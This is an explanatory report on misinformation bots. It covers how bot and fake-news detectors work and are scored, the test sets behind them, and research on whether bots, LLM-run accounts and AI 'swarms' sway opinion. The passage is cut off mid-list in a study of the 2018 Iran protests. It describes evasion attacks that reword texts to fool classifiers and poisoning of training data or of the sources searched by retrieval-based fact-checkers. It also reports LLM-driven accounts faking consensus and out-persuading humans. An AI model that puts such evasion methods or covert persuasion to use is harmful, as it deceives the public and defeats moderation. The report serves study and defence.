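# Misinformation bots and adversarial attacks on sentiment analysis and fake-news detectors

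## What are misinformation bots, and how do the tools that look for them work?

A misinformation bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software to spread or amplify false or misleading content. These accounts post, reply, follow and share, often in groups, and can make a story look far more popular than it is. Researchers and platforms look for the accounts and the stories they spread with machine-learning models, which take in a text or an account and return a label such as "fake", "negative" or "bot". These models make mistakes, and people who want to evade detection can cause errors deliberately by rewording a story, changing how an account behaves, or planting material in a model's training data.

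*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation broadly, as false or misleading information regardless of intent. That definition suits work on detectors, since nothing in a post reliably shows what its author intended. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines it more narrowly, as falsehood that people share without meaning harm. In that report, disinformation is falsehood that people share knowingly in order to harm, and mal-information is genuine material, often private, that they publish to do damage. The report avoids the term "fake news" as inadequate and increasingly politicised. Computer scientists still use it, and "fake-news detector" is their usual name for a model that labels a news item or claim as real or fake.

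### Bots, trolls and accounts run by language models

*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) defines a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. The definition includes harmless bots, such as news feeds and customer-service responders. Bots that aren't designed to cause harm can still do so. After the Boston marathon bombing, for example, bots that retweeted posts without checking them helped spread false accusations.

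Older bots run a script that reposts certain accounts, follows others, or posts a link at set times. A troll account, by contrast, has a person writing its posts under a false name. The Russian accounts active around the 2016 US election are the standard example. Trolls can serve the same purpose as bots, but a tool that looks for automation isn't designed to detect them.

Since about 2023, some accounts have also posted text generated by language models. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early network of 1,140 such accounts on Twitter, called fox8. ChatGPT sometimes calls itself an AI language model when it refuses a request, and some accounts had posted these refusals by mistake. A search for the phrase found 9,112 accounts, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about three quarters belonged to people quoting the chatbot. The rest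 included a group that kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Accounts in this group used stolen selfies, were densely connected by follows, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The search would have missed operators who filtered out the refusals, so fox8 probably represents the more careless operators.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how common bots are. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) repeats an estimate that 9–15% of Twitter users were bots in 2017. Twitter claimed that bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users, and Elon Musk, while negotiating to buy the company, said the figure was much higher. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues point out in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) that platforms keep their removal systems secret, so the public has to rely on detectors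 that researchers build.

### From words to a label

Most of these detectors are supervised classifiers. People label a set of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model labels new items.

A sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive, negative or neutral, is the simplest place to see the steps. The program first cuts the text into words or pieces of words and turns them into numbers. It may simply count words and short runs of words. Newer systems give each word a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, such that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The model then computes a score. In a linear classifier, the plainest kind, the score is a weighted sum:

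$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, n_i(x)$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in text $x$, and $w_i$ is the word's weight, learned in training. A score above zero means "positive" and one below zero means "negative".

If "disaster" has a weight of −1.6, "growth" has +1.0 and every other word has zero, the weights in the sentence "The region reports growth a year after the disaster" add up to −0.6, so the label is negative. A neural network replaces the single list of weights with many layers of calculation, so the effect of "disaster" depends on the words around it. The last step is much the same, with the network computing a score for each label and outputting the label with the highest score.

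### Fake-news detectors

Some fake-news detectors work from the text alone. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) describes one for short political statements. The detector represents each word as a ready-made vector of 300 numbers. Small filters then slide along the statement and respond to patterns two, three or four words long, with 128 filters for each length. The network keeps the strongest responses, combines them, and turns the result into a probability for each of six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". It relies only on word patterns and the labels that went with them in training, and doesn't check the statement against any outside source.

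Other detectors use the reactions to a story. According to *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), people write fake news to mislead, so the text alone may not be enough to identify it, whereas a comment from a credible user saying the story is fake is a strong signal. The data behind *Fake News Detection through Graph Comment Advanced Learning* (2020) include the words of each comment, its counts of replies, retweets and likes, and details of the commenter such as the number of followers. Some models also treat the spread of a story as a graph, with accounts as points and shares as links, and classify its shape. The obvious weakness of these detectors is that strangers supply most of their input.

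Evidence-based detectors come closest to what a human fact-checker does. The system turns the claim into a search query, retrieves documents from the web or a stored collection, ranks them, compares the best ones with the claim and gives a verdict. Often a language model does the comparing, with the retrieved documents in its input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Evidence-based detectors assess truth more directly than the other designs, but their verdicts can be no better than the documents they retrieve.

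### Bot detectors

A bot detector labels an account rather than a text. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) define the detector as a function $f(T, P, N)$ that returns 1 for a bot and 0 for a human. For a user $U$, $T$ is the user's posts, $P$ is profile properties such as the follower count, and $N$ is the user's neighbours, meaning the accounts that follow $U$ or that $U$ follows.

According to Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, early detectors applied simple rules about posting rates or lopsided follower numbers. Later ones compute many features and use a trained model to weigh them. Ferrara, Varol and their co-authors list the typical features: the pattern of retweets and mentions around an account, its age and language, statistics on its contacts, the time between its posts, its grammar, and the emotional tone of its posts. Because tone is one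 of these features, a bot detector can contain a sentiment classifier, and the classifier's errors can then cause errors in bot detection.

One feature that detection tools use is an account's "reputation", which is its number of followers divided by the sum of its followers and the accounts it follows. A celebrity scores near 1, while an account that follows thousands but has almost no followers scores near 0. In Feng and colleagues' data, only about 60% of bots scored below 0.5. More recent systems also use the graph of connections between accounts, and *TwiBot-22* (2022) reports that the leading methods generally do so.

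Analysts can also look for bots by comparing accounts with each other instead of judging them one at a time. They measure how similar accounts are in their timing, retweets and the links they share, then group those that behave alike. Behavioural detection is the general term for finding fake accounts by timing, technical traces and coordination instead of by what they say. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses a similar approach to find what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts use false identities together to mislead people. Yang and Menczer note that grouping methods are precise in particular cases but work poorly on new ones, because each study defines similarity in its own way.

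### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, and a detector flags 80 of the bots along with 45 of the 900 humans. Its recall, the share of bots it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

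Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes. The false-positive rate is the share of humans the detector wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flagged accounts belong to real people. Ferrara, Varol and their co-authors call false positives the worst type of error, because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a genuine user.

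Accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when most accounts belong to one class. This detector classifies 93.5% of accounts correctly, but one that flagged nobody would get 90%. F1 is also incomplete, since it ignores the humans whom the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Hays and colleagues add that accuracy and F1 both change with the proportion of bots in the data, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare.

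### The test sets

Research on attacks repeatedly uses four datasets. Shu and colleagues assembled PolitiFact and GossipCop, both named after fact-checking websites. Wang built LIAR, and Feng and colleagues built TwiBot-20.

| Test set | Contents | Date | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 432 fake and 624 real political news articles | Published 2018 | Journalists and experts at PolitiFact |
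| GossipCop | 5,323 fake and 16,817 real entertainment stories | Published 2018 | Fake: GossipCop scores under 5 out of 10. Real: everything from E! Online |
| LIAR | 12,836 short statements, mostly on US politics | Mainly 2007–2016 | PolitiFact editors, on a six-step scale |
| TwiBot-20 | 229,573 Twitter users, most of them without a label | July–September 2020 | Crowd workers and the research team; verified accounts count as human |

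The last column matters more than the sizes. GossipCop mostly rates stories that turn out to be false, so Shu and colleagues took their real examples from a single outlet, the entertainment site E! Online. A model can therefore do well on this set by recognising E! Online's house style. For TwiBot-20, five crowd workers looked at each account and four had to agree on the label. The researchers settled the remaining cases by messaging the users or examining the accounts themselves. They report 63,816 judgements, which implies that only about 12,800 accounts were labelled this way; the other users fill out the network.

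LIAR is the hardest of the four, and results on it suggest that a statement's wording reveals little about whether it is true. Wang's text-only network picked the right label out of six for 27.0% of unseen statements, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) reports 34.5% as the best result its author could find for the same task.

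All four datasets predate ChatGPT. TwiBot-22, the successor to TwiBot-20, is larger, with a million users, but its labels come from hand-written rules combined with existing classifiers. Its creators say these labels are 10.5% more accurate than the old ones. Even so, a detector's high score on TwiBot-22 partly reflects its agreement with other detectors.

### Cues and truth

Detectors learn whatever features distinguish the two sets of examples they are trained on. Falsehood itself is not visible in a text or a profile, so they learn features that often accompany it, such as an angry tone, a breathless style, a favourite topic or a posting rhythm.

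Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, call these cues shortcuts and measure how far detectors rely on them. They examined sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which is a measure of how improbable a wording is under a language model. Fake and real items were largely similar on all four, though they differed notably in some collections. The researchers then changed how the cues were paired with the true and false labels. In one version, most fake items in the training data were negative in tone and most real ones positive, while the test data reversed this. A model that judged truth would have been unaffected. A detector built on DeBERTa, a pre-trained language model, scored 89.7% on a set of rumours after training on an ordinary random sample. With the altered data it scored 31.0%, well below random guessing, because it had learned to rely on tone.

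The effect varied by dataset. The same manipulation lowered accuracy by only five points on PolitiFact, from 90.0% to 85.0%, and accuracy on GossipCop rose from 47.6% to 57.1%. The GossipCop figures equal 10 and 12 out of 21, so the test portion may have been very small and the rise may mean nothing. Wan and colleagues found stronger evidence when they had a language model rewrite the items so that tone and truth went together. Fake-news detectors trained on the rewritten items worked passably as sentiment classifiers, although nobody had trained them for that.

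Bot detectors can also score well by relying on quirks in how a dataset was collected or labelled. Hays and colleagues showed that checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gives 82% accuracy on TwiBot-20, about five points below the best published system. Much of this accuracy comes from the dataset's rule of labelling every verified account as human. In another popular dataset, a single yes/no question about the word "earthquake" nearly separated people from bots, because the genuine users came from an earlier project on natural disasters. When the team trained a model on nine other datasets and tested it on TwiBot-20, accuracy fell to 52%.

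Researchers disagree about why bot detectors become less accurate over time. Botometer, a well-known public tool, scored 96% on a 2017 dataset and 56% on TwiBot-20, and Feng and colleagues took the drop as a sign that bots had evolved to escape detection. They also found that bots in their data tweeted less than humans, the reverse of what earlier work had led them to expect. Bots may well have changed, but the results of Hays and colleagues suggest that much of the drop occurred because each dataset reflects how its makers collected it, and a model trained on one learns little about the next.

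Cues are still useful for catching spammers who take no precautions. Detectors that rely on them become vulnerable when someone has a reason to change the cues, because that person can do so without changing the false claim.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong while a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation*, give the definition for images. If a classifier $f$ labels an image $x$ correctly as $y$, an adversarial example is $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a change too small for a person to notice and $f(x + \delta) \neq y$. Text needs a different version, because nobody can add a faint noise to a word. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, an adversarial example is a text $x'$ such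 that

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad x' \text{ close in meaning to } x.$$

In the toy classifier, changing one word can be enough. If "setback" has a weight of −0.3, replacing "disaster" with it raises the score from −0.6 to +0.7 and flips the label to positive, though the sentence still reports the same growth after the same event.

"Setback" is arguably milder, so the sentiment may have shifted a little. Such a shift matters more in sentiment analysis, where the wording is part of what the model should measure, than in fake-news detection, where a false claim stays false in any faithful paraphrase. Researchers check closeness of meaning with automatic similarity scores, human raters, or both, and their results depend heavily on how strict these checks are. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorts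 the alterations by size: single characters, whole words, or sentences that the attacker adds, deletes or paraphrases.

An evasion attack changes an input to fool a trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the subject, traces such attacks to linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. A poisoning attack tampers with the data a model uses. If someone added enough cheerful posts containing "disaster" to the toy classifier's training set, the weight of that word would move towards zero, and the classifier would rate later reports of disasters as less negative than it should. With an evidence-based detector, an attacker can plant documents in the sources it searches without changing the model.

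An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals. Someone who could read the toy classifier's weights, for example, would see that "disaster" is the word to replace. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the outputs, so they have to submit variants of a text and watch how the outputs change. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have. White-box tests are mainly useful for showing how a system holds up in the worst case.

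The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that it turns into errors. If a detector labels 90 of 100 articles correctly and an attack flips 45 of those, the success rate is 50% and accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. A success rate means little without the limits placed on the attacker and the test used to check that the altered texts kept their meaning. An attacker allowed to change half the words and query the model thousands of times will succeed more often than one allowed to change two words and try once. A loose test of meaning will count some texts as successes even though they no longer make the original claim.

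## Do misinformation bots change what people think?

Saying that bots influenced an election can mean that they posted a great deal about it, that people saw and shared those posts, or that some people changed their beliefs or votes. There is good evidence of heavy posting, although the amount depends on which accounts count as bots, and fair evidence that people share the posts. Nobody has shown convincingly that bots in a social media feed changed how people voted. A survey of American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign found no measurable change linked to seeing posts from Russian accounts.

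### How much do bots post?

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, ran bot-detection algorithms on accounts discussing the election and attributed about one-fifth of the conversation to bots. They warned that bots could alter public opinion, but they measured the bots' activity, not its effect on opinion.

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied the same election with a different rule and got about half that figure. They flagged an account on a given day if it passed ten tweets, posted at least five times between midnight and six in the morning, repeated the same text three times, or was newly created and unusually busy. An account flagged on more than half of its days counted as a bot. This rule classed 0.2% of the accounts in the US sample as bots, and they wrote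 8% of the tweets. For Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the figures were 0.24% and 12.4%. The tweet counts in the paper's appendix give different shares of tweets, about 10% for the US and 8% for Britain.

In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) reported a far higher share of bots. They studied Twitter posts about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion in late 2019 and classed 44,121 of 93,499 accounts (47%) as bots. Most of this roughly two-hundredfold gap probably comes from the labelling, though climate protests may well attract a larger share of bots than elections do. Li and colleagues required a high score from Botometer and agreement from at least one model of their own, whereas Gorodnichenko and colleagues required heavy posting day after day.

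Both rules mislabel some accounts. A rule about heavy posting will flag some people who tweet a lot. One of the example bots in the economists' appendix averaged 87 tweets a day, many of them insults aimed at named users, which sounds more like an obsessive person than a script. In the rule's favour, half of the accounts it flagged later disappeared from Twitter, compared with about 20% of the others. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also report that their labels matched Botometer's for 90% of accounts, but this is weak support. If the rule flags one account in 400 and its labels differ from Botometer's for a tenth of all accounts, Botometer must have flagged roughly forty times as many bots, assuming the accounts they checked were typical. Botometer's labels are also unreliable, as the earlier tests on unfamiliar data showed.

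A small number of very active accounts, automated or not, can write around a tenth of the tweets about a national vote, and this is the finding that holds up.

### Do people share what bots post?

Most tweets get few or no retweets, whoever writes them. Original tweets averaged half a retweet in the Brexit data and 0.3 in the US data, so Gorodnichenko and colleagues looked only at tweets with more than five. Among these, people retweeted bots only slightly less than they retweeted each other, and nearly all of the reaction came within two hours. In the climate data, 54% of the messages that humans retweeted came from bots. Nearly half the accounts in that data were labeled as bots, so this is roughly the share one would expect if people retweeted without regard to whether an account was a bot.

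A newer method avoids the labelling problem by tracking stories instead of accounts. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described using it in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They traced 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had invented and spread through social media influencers. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". Warren and Linvill compared the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that included the word before and after the story appeared. Each story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about him in the following week.

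That is a lot of attention for a fabricated story, but the count includes posts by the campaign's own influencers and doesn't show whether people believed a story or were mocking it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have drawn more attention than most. Linvill argues that the campaign is mainly trying to change what people talk about, rather than make them believe the stories.

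### The Brexit and Trump estimates

The best-known attempt to get from tweets to votes is also by Gorodnichenko and colleagues. They cut the campaign into ten-minute intervals and asked whether the number of bot tweets in one interval predicted the number of human tweets in later ones. In simplified form, their equation for the humans on side $X$ is

$$\ln H^{X}_{t+h} = \alpha_h \ln B^{X}_{t} + \beta_h \ln B^{Y}_{t} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

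Here $H^{X}_{t+h}$ is the number of tweets by humans on side $X$, $h$ intervals after time $t$. $B^{X}_{t}$ and $B^{Y}_{t}$ are the numbers of tweets by bots on the same side and on the opposing side. The controls cover earlier tweets by everyone, the hour of the week and the day of the campaign. The coefficient $\alpha_h$ is the percentage by which human tweets rise when same-side bot tweets rise by 1%. Multiplying $\alpha_h$ by the average ratio of human to bot tweets gives the number of additional human tweets per additional bot tweet.

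Each extra tweet from a pro-Leave bot was associated with about two extra tweets from human Leave supporters, and each extra tweet from a pro-Remain bot with about 0.7 from human Remain supporters. Bots had almost no effect on the other side, and the extra activity faded within two to four hours. The US pattern was similar. If these figures reflect influence, bots mostly made people who already agreed with them tweet more. The economists think bots could increase polarisation this way, but they measured tweets, not how far apart people's views were.

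The figures may not reflect influence. The method tests whether one series helps to predict another, which economists call Granger causality, and a third factor can drive both, most obviously breaking news. When the researchers controlled for the volume of stories from 50 US and six British news outlets, the results barely changed. This makes news coverage a less likely explanation, but a televised debate or a viral post elsewhere could still have prompted activity in both groups.

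Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Some of the apparent influence of bots on humans could be bots responding to humans. The equation assumes that bots don't do this within the same ten minutes, but many bots are built to retweet people and can do so in seconds. In the researchers' data, for every ten popular human tweets about Brexit, bots made two retweets in the first ten minutes and humans made 40. The bots' response was small, but bots also produced only about a tenth of the traffic.

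To estimate the effect on votes, the researchers calculated what human tweeting would have looked like without the bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.76% of the human tweets that took a side were for Leave. Without bots, the model gives 60.69%. They then compared British regions and found that a region with one more percentage point of pro-Leave tweets had about 0.54 points more Leave votes. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

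$$0.54 \times (62.76 - 60.69) \approx 1.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

In the US, the same calculation gives 3.62 points, but in favour of Hillary Clinton. The model estimates that 54.13% of human tweets would have been pro-Trump without bots, compared with the actual 48.09%, because tweets for Clinton surged in the last days of the campaign.

The step from tweets to votes is weak because regions full of Leave supporters produce both Leave tweets and Leave votes. The two would go together even if no tweet changed a vote, so adding bot-inspired tweets to a region wouldn't necessarily add votes. The British figure is also very imprecise. The paper's chart of the twelve regions shows a slope of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50, which would put the effect between about one point against Leave and three points in its favour.

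Even if the estimate is accurate, an effect that size would not have changed the referendum result. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, and would still have had 50.8% without the 1.12 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2018), used a slope of 0.85 and estimated a larger effect of 1.76 points for Leave, along with 3.23 points for Clinton. Subtracting 1.76 would still have left a narrow Leave majority. The 2018 abstract said bots "could contribute to the vote outcomes". By 2021, the researchers had dropped that phrase and moved the vote calculation to an appendix, and they wrote that "we cannot determine causal effects beyond reasonable doubt".

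They also looked for people who changed sides, counting a switch when somebody posted for one campaign, retweeted a bot from the other, and then posted for the bot's campaign. About 10% of active human users in the Brexit sample did this at least once, and about 6% in the US sample. The labels came from hashtags and keywords, so a sarcastic tweet could count as a switch. The paper also doesn't give the rate of switching after people retweeted a human, so we can't tell whether the bots made any difference.

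### Activists who met bots

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on individuals. They took 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot in the Extinction Rebellion discussion, and compared them with 184 similar users who hadn't. They followed both groups for 30 days before and after the encounter. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group:

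$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{exposed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{matched}}$$

People's tweets became more negative after they encountered a bot, as scored from −1 to 1 by an automatic sentiment tool. People who encountered "astroturf" bots, which pose as grassroots political supporters, tweeted more afterwards, with about one extra tweet for every two encounters. People who encountered other kinds of bot tweeted less.

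Overall, people's support for the protests didn't change after they encountered a bot. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each person's position from their tweets, and the ratings before and after the encounter were statistically indistinguishable. Among people who met a bot, 7% reversed their position completely and another 9% moved towards neutrality, compared with 6% and 10% of the matched users.

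It is hard to tell whether the bots caused users' tone to become more negative. People chose to reply, and someone who replies to a provocative post may already be in a bad mood or be getting drawn into an argument. The researchers matched users on profile statistics such as follower counts, which are poor indicators of either. A better comparison group would be people who had just replied to an equally provocative human. Some of the accounts labelled as bots were also probably people, which makes the bots' effect even harder to isolate.

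The same data also show influence running both ways. In all four bursts of activity the researchers examined, the number of bot tweets helped predict the number of human tweets about half an hour later. In three of the four, human tweets also predicted bot tweets, and in the burst about protests at a football game, they did so more strongly than bot tweets predicted human ones.

With only 487 users, the study could easily have missed a shift in support of one or two percentage points, so the lack of change is weak evidence too. It does suggest that arguing with a bot didn't commonly turn supporters into opponents.

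### What surveys found

Tweets are a poor guide to belief, because people's posts don't always show whether they have changed their minds. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) instead surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to the posts that had appeared in each person's feed. They then checked which of those posts came from accounts that Twitter had tied to Russia's influence campaign. Most of these accounts were trolls, so the study offers only indirect evidence about bots.

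1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and the people who saw the most were strongly Republican. Respondents saw far more from American news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

The survey deals with reverse causation better than the tweet studies do. Strong Republicans were more likely both to see the Russian posts and to vote for Trump, so a single survey would have made the posts look persuasive. The researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, so they could measure change. They also didn't need a bot detector, since they worked from a list of known accounts. But that list may have been incomplete, and people don't read every post that appears in their feeds. Both problems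 would tend to hide a real effect.

The main objection to the study is its low statistical power. A survey of 1,500 people measures a simple percentage to within about 2.5 points either way, and comparisons between groups are less precise. Because exposure was so concentrated, the results also depend largely on a few heavily exposed people. Trump won the election by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and no survey of this size could detect or exclude an effect that small. The study also covered only Twitter. It is still good evidence that Russian accounts didn't shift large numbers of voters there. One reason they wouldn't have is that most of the posts reached people who had already made up their minds.

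### Language models can persuade people in conversation

All of this evidence on attitudes and votes predates ChatGPT. Language models have since given the operators of fake accounts a cheap way to hold a tailored conversation with each target, which they lacked in 2016. In experiments, such conversations do change people's stated views.

The largest recent test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with either a language model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

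The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The models moved people another 4.6 points, about 13 more than the control chat. Of the participants who began opposed to the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, a model raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did, so the effect isn't limited to ratings on a scale.

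Much of the models' advantage came from providing more information. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it still moved people by nearly ten points, about as well as debaters who had received extra coaching.

Other experiments had similar results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four leading models and found that all of them were persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most and Grok 4 the least. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes experiments around national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots shifted voters several times as much as typical political ads do. Tadepalli also cites a 2025 pooled analysis of seven earlier studies, which found models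 about as persuasive as humans on average, so their clear lead over humans is recent. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *The Persuasion Machine*, discuss evidence that talking to a chatbot can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

### Why a feed is different

People in these experiments agreed to take part and paid attention. In the four-model comparison, the median participant typed 68 words and received 757 from the chatbot. Few people would read 757 words of political argument from a stranger on social media. Social media users can scroll past, block the account or read a reply from somebody who disagrees, while a participant hears only one side for a quarter of an hour. Participants also don't choose who tries to persuade them. Judging by the Brexit data, people on social media mostly follow and share accounts they already agree with.

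A bot's effect on public opinion depends on both how many people it reaches and how much it moves each one. If a conversation moves a person by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred has one, the electorate's average moves by 0.13 points. A person can also move 13 points on a policy scale without changing their vote.

But bots can also reply to people or send them private messages instead of just posting in a feed, and the experiment with the slowed-down model suggests that short messages persuade people who are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations. It's still unclear how many people would talk to such an account for long enough to be persuaded, and the experiments don't measure this because they recruited people to talk.

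Tadepalli argues that the persuasion seen in the laboratory has not carried over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if it had, there should be visible signs, and Tadepalli finds none. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects. It is weaker against small ones, which nobody would notice without a careful study, and few outsiders have the platform data to do one.

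Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University who studies influence operations, is more cautious. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), published in October, assesses that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. She describes Iranian and Russian propagandists using these tools, which by itself is evidence about how campaigns are produced rather than whether they change opinions.

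### Could bots create a false consensus?

Some researchers think the greater danger is that bots can make a view look popular, rather than that they can argue for it well. People often judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to believe, so a set of accounts that look independent and all agree could influence them without making a good argument. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and many co-authors made this case in *Science* in 2026, warning that "swarms" of AI accounts could join online communities, learn how the members talk and create the appearance of broad agreement.

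In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that coordinate, persist over time and adapt as they carry out an influence operation. This excludes both a person who uses a chatbot to write posts and a set of fake profiles that one operator runs centrally. The fox8 network of 2023 fell well short of this definition. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest where institutions and news media are weak, and use Mali and Ethiopia as case studies.

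The argument avoids several of the objections to the persuasion experiments, because false consensus doesn't require a long conversation and could work on people who only glance at a thread. But the evidence for it is limited. Schroeder and colleagues write that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Tadepalli's challenge also applies here, since cheap fake crowds have existed for years and nobody has shown that they changed what a population believes. The results from 2016 are another reason for doubt, because if bots mostly reach people who already agree with them, a fake crowd will strengthen views more often than it creates them. A swarm that entered opposing communities in disguise might avoid that limit, but nobody knows whether it could do so for long without members noticing.

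A false consensus could also matter without changing any voter's mind. Linvill points out that politicians may treat what they see online as a sign of what the public thinks, and act on it. Voter surveys like the one by Eady and colleagues would not detect this influence. To find it, researchers would have to ask politicians what they believed about public opinion before and after a campaign of fake posts.

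## How do bots distort sentiment analysis?

Companies, campaigns and researchers often run a sentiment classifier over thousands of posts and combine the labels into one figure, such as "40% of posts about this policy are negative". Bots can distort that figure by posting so much that it no longer reflects people's opinions, even if the classifier labels every post correctly. Bot operators can also word posts so that the classifier mislabels them but human readers still understand them.

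### Flooding the sample

Suppose that a share $h$ of people's posts and a share $s$ of bots' posts are negative, and that bots write a share $b$ of all posts. A classifier that makes no mistakes will then measure a negative share of

$$m = (1-b)h + bs$$

Subtracting $h$ from both sides gives the error, $m - h = b(s - h)$. Bots distort the total only if they write a sizeable share of the posts and differ in tone from people.

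In a hypothetical example, people write 10,000 posts about a policy, 40% of them negative, and bots add 2,500 posts, 90% of them negative. The bots account for a fifth of all posts and raise the measured negative share from 40% to 50%.

An analyst can run a bot detector first and drop the accounts it flags. If the detector removes 85% of the bot posts and wrongly removes 10% of the human ones, 375 bot posts and 9,000 human posts remain, and the measured share falls to 42%. But if the bots change their behaviour so that the detector catches only 40% of their posts, 1,500 remain and the measured share goes back up to about 47%. The operators have distorted the sentiment figure by evading the bot detector, without altering the sentiment classifier.

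This example assumes that the people the filter removes by mistake are typical, but they may not be. Bot detectors often use tone as a feature, so the filter could mistake angry people for bots more often than calm ones. If 70% of the human posts it wrongly removed were negative, the measured share would be 38.8%, slightly below the true figure.

The analyst also has to choose a cut-off score, and a lower one removes more bots but also more people. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) gives the example of a cut-off of 0.96 out of 1, at which one in ten flagged accounts would still be human.

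Some researchers filter accounts by opinion instead. Mahmood, Khan and Ramzan (2020), in *On Modelling for Bias-Aware Sentiment Analysis and Its Impact in Twitter*, call an account biased if at least 90% of its tweets have the same sentiment, and they recalculate the total without those accounts. This would remove a bot that only complains, but it would also remove a person who is consistently unhappy about something, whose opinion the analyst presumably wants to count. The formula also removes everyone with only one tweet, because a single tweet always meets the 90% threshold.

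A simpler precaution is to count each account once, however much it posts. If the 2,500 bot posts in the example came from 50 accounts and the human posts from 5,000 people, bots would make up only 1% of the accounts, and the measured share would be about 40.5%. An operator can get around this by using more accounts, but that costs more than posting more often from the same ones.

### The Iranian protests

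Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, measured the tone of bots and people during the protests that spread through Iran at the turn of 2018. They collected 899,745 tweets containing the word "Iran" over 24 hours on 30 and 31 December 2017, and checked them against four rules:

- The tweet came through one of 97 apps that the researchers found suspicious, some of them well-known automation services.
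- The account had more than 100 followers and followed about as many accounts as followed it. Bots that follow each other back often end up with this pattern.
- The account posted more than 165 tweets a day, which put it among the most active 5%.
- The text was identical to another tweet but wasn't marked as a retweet.

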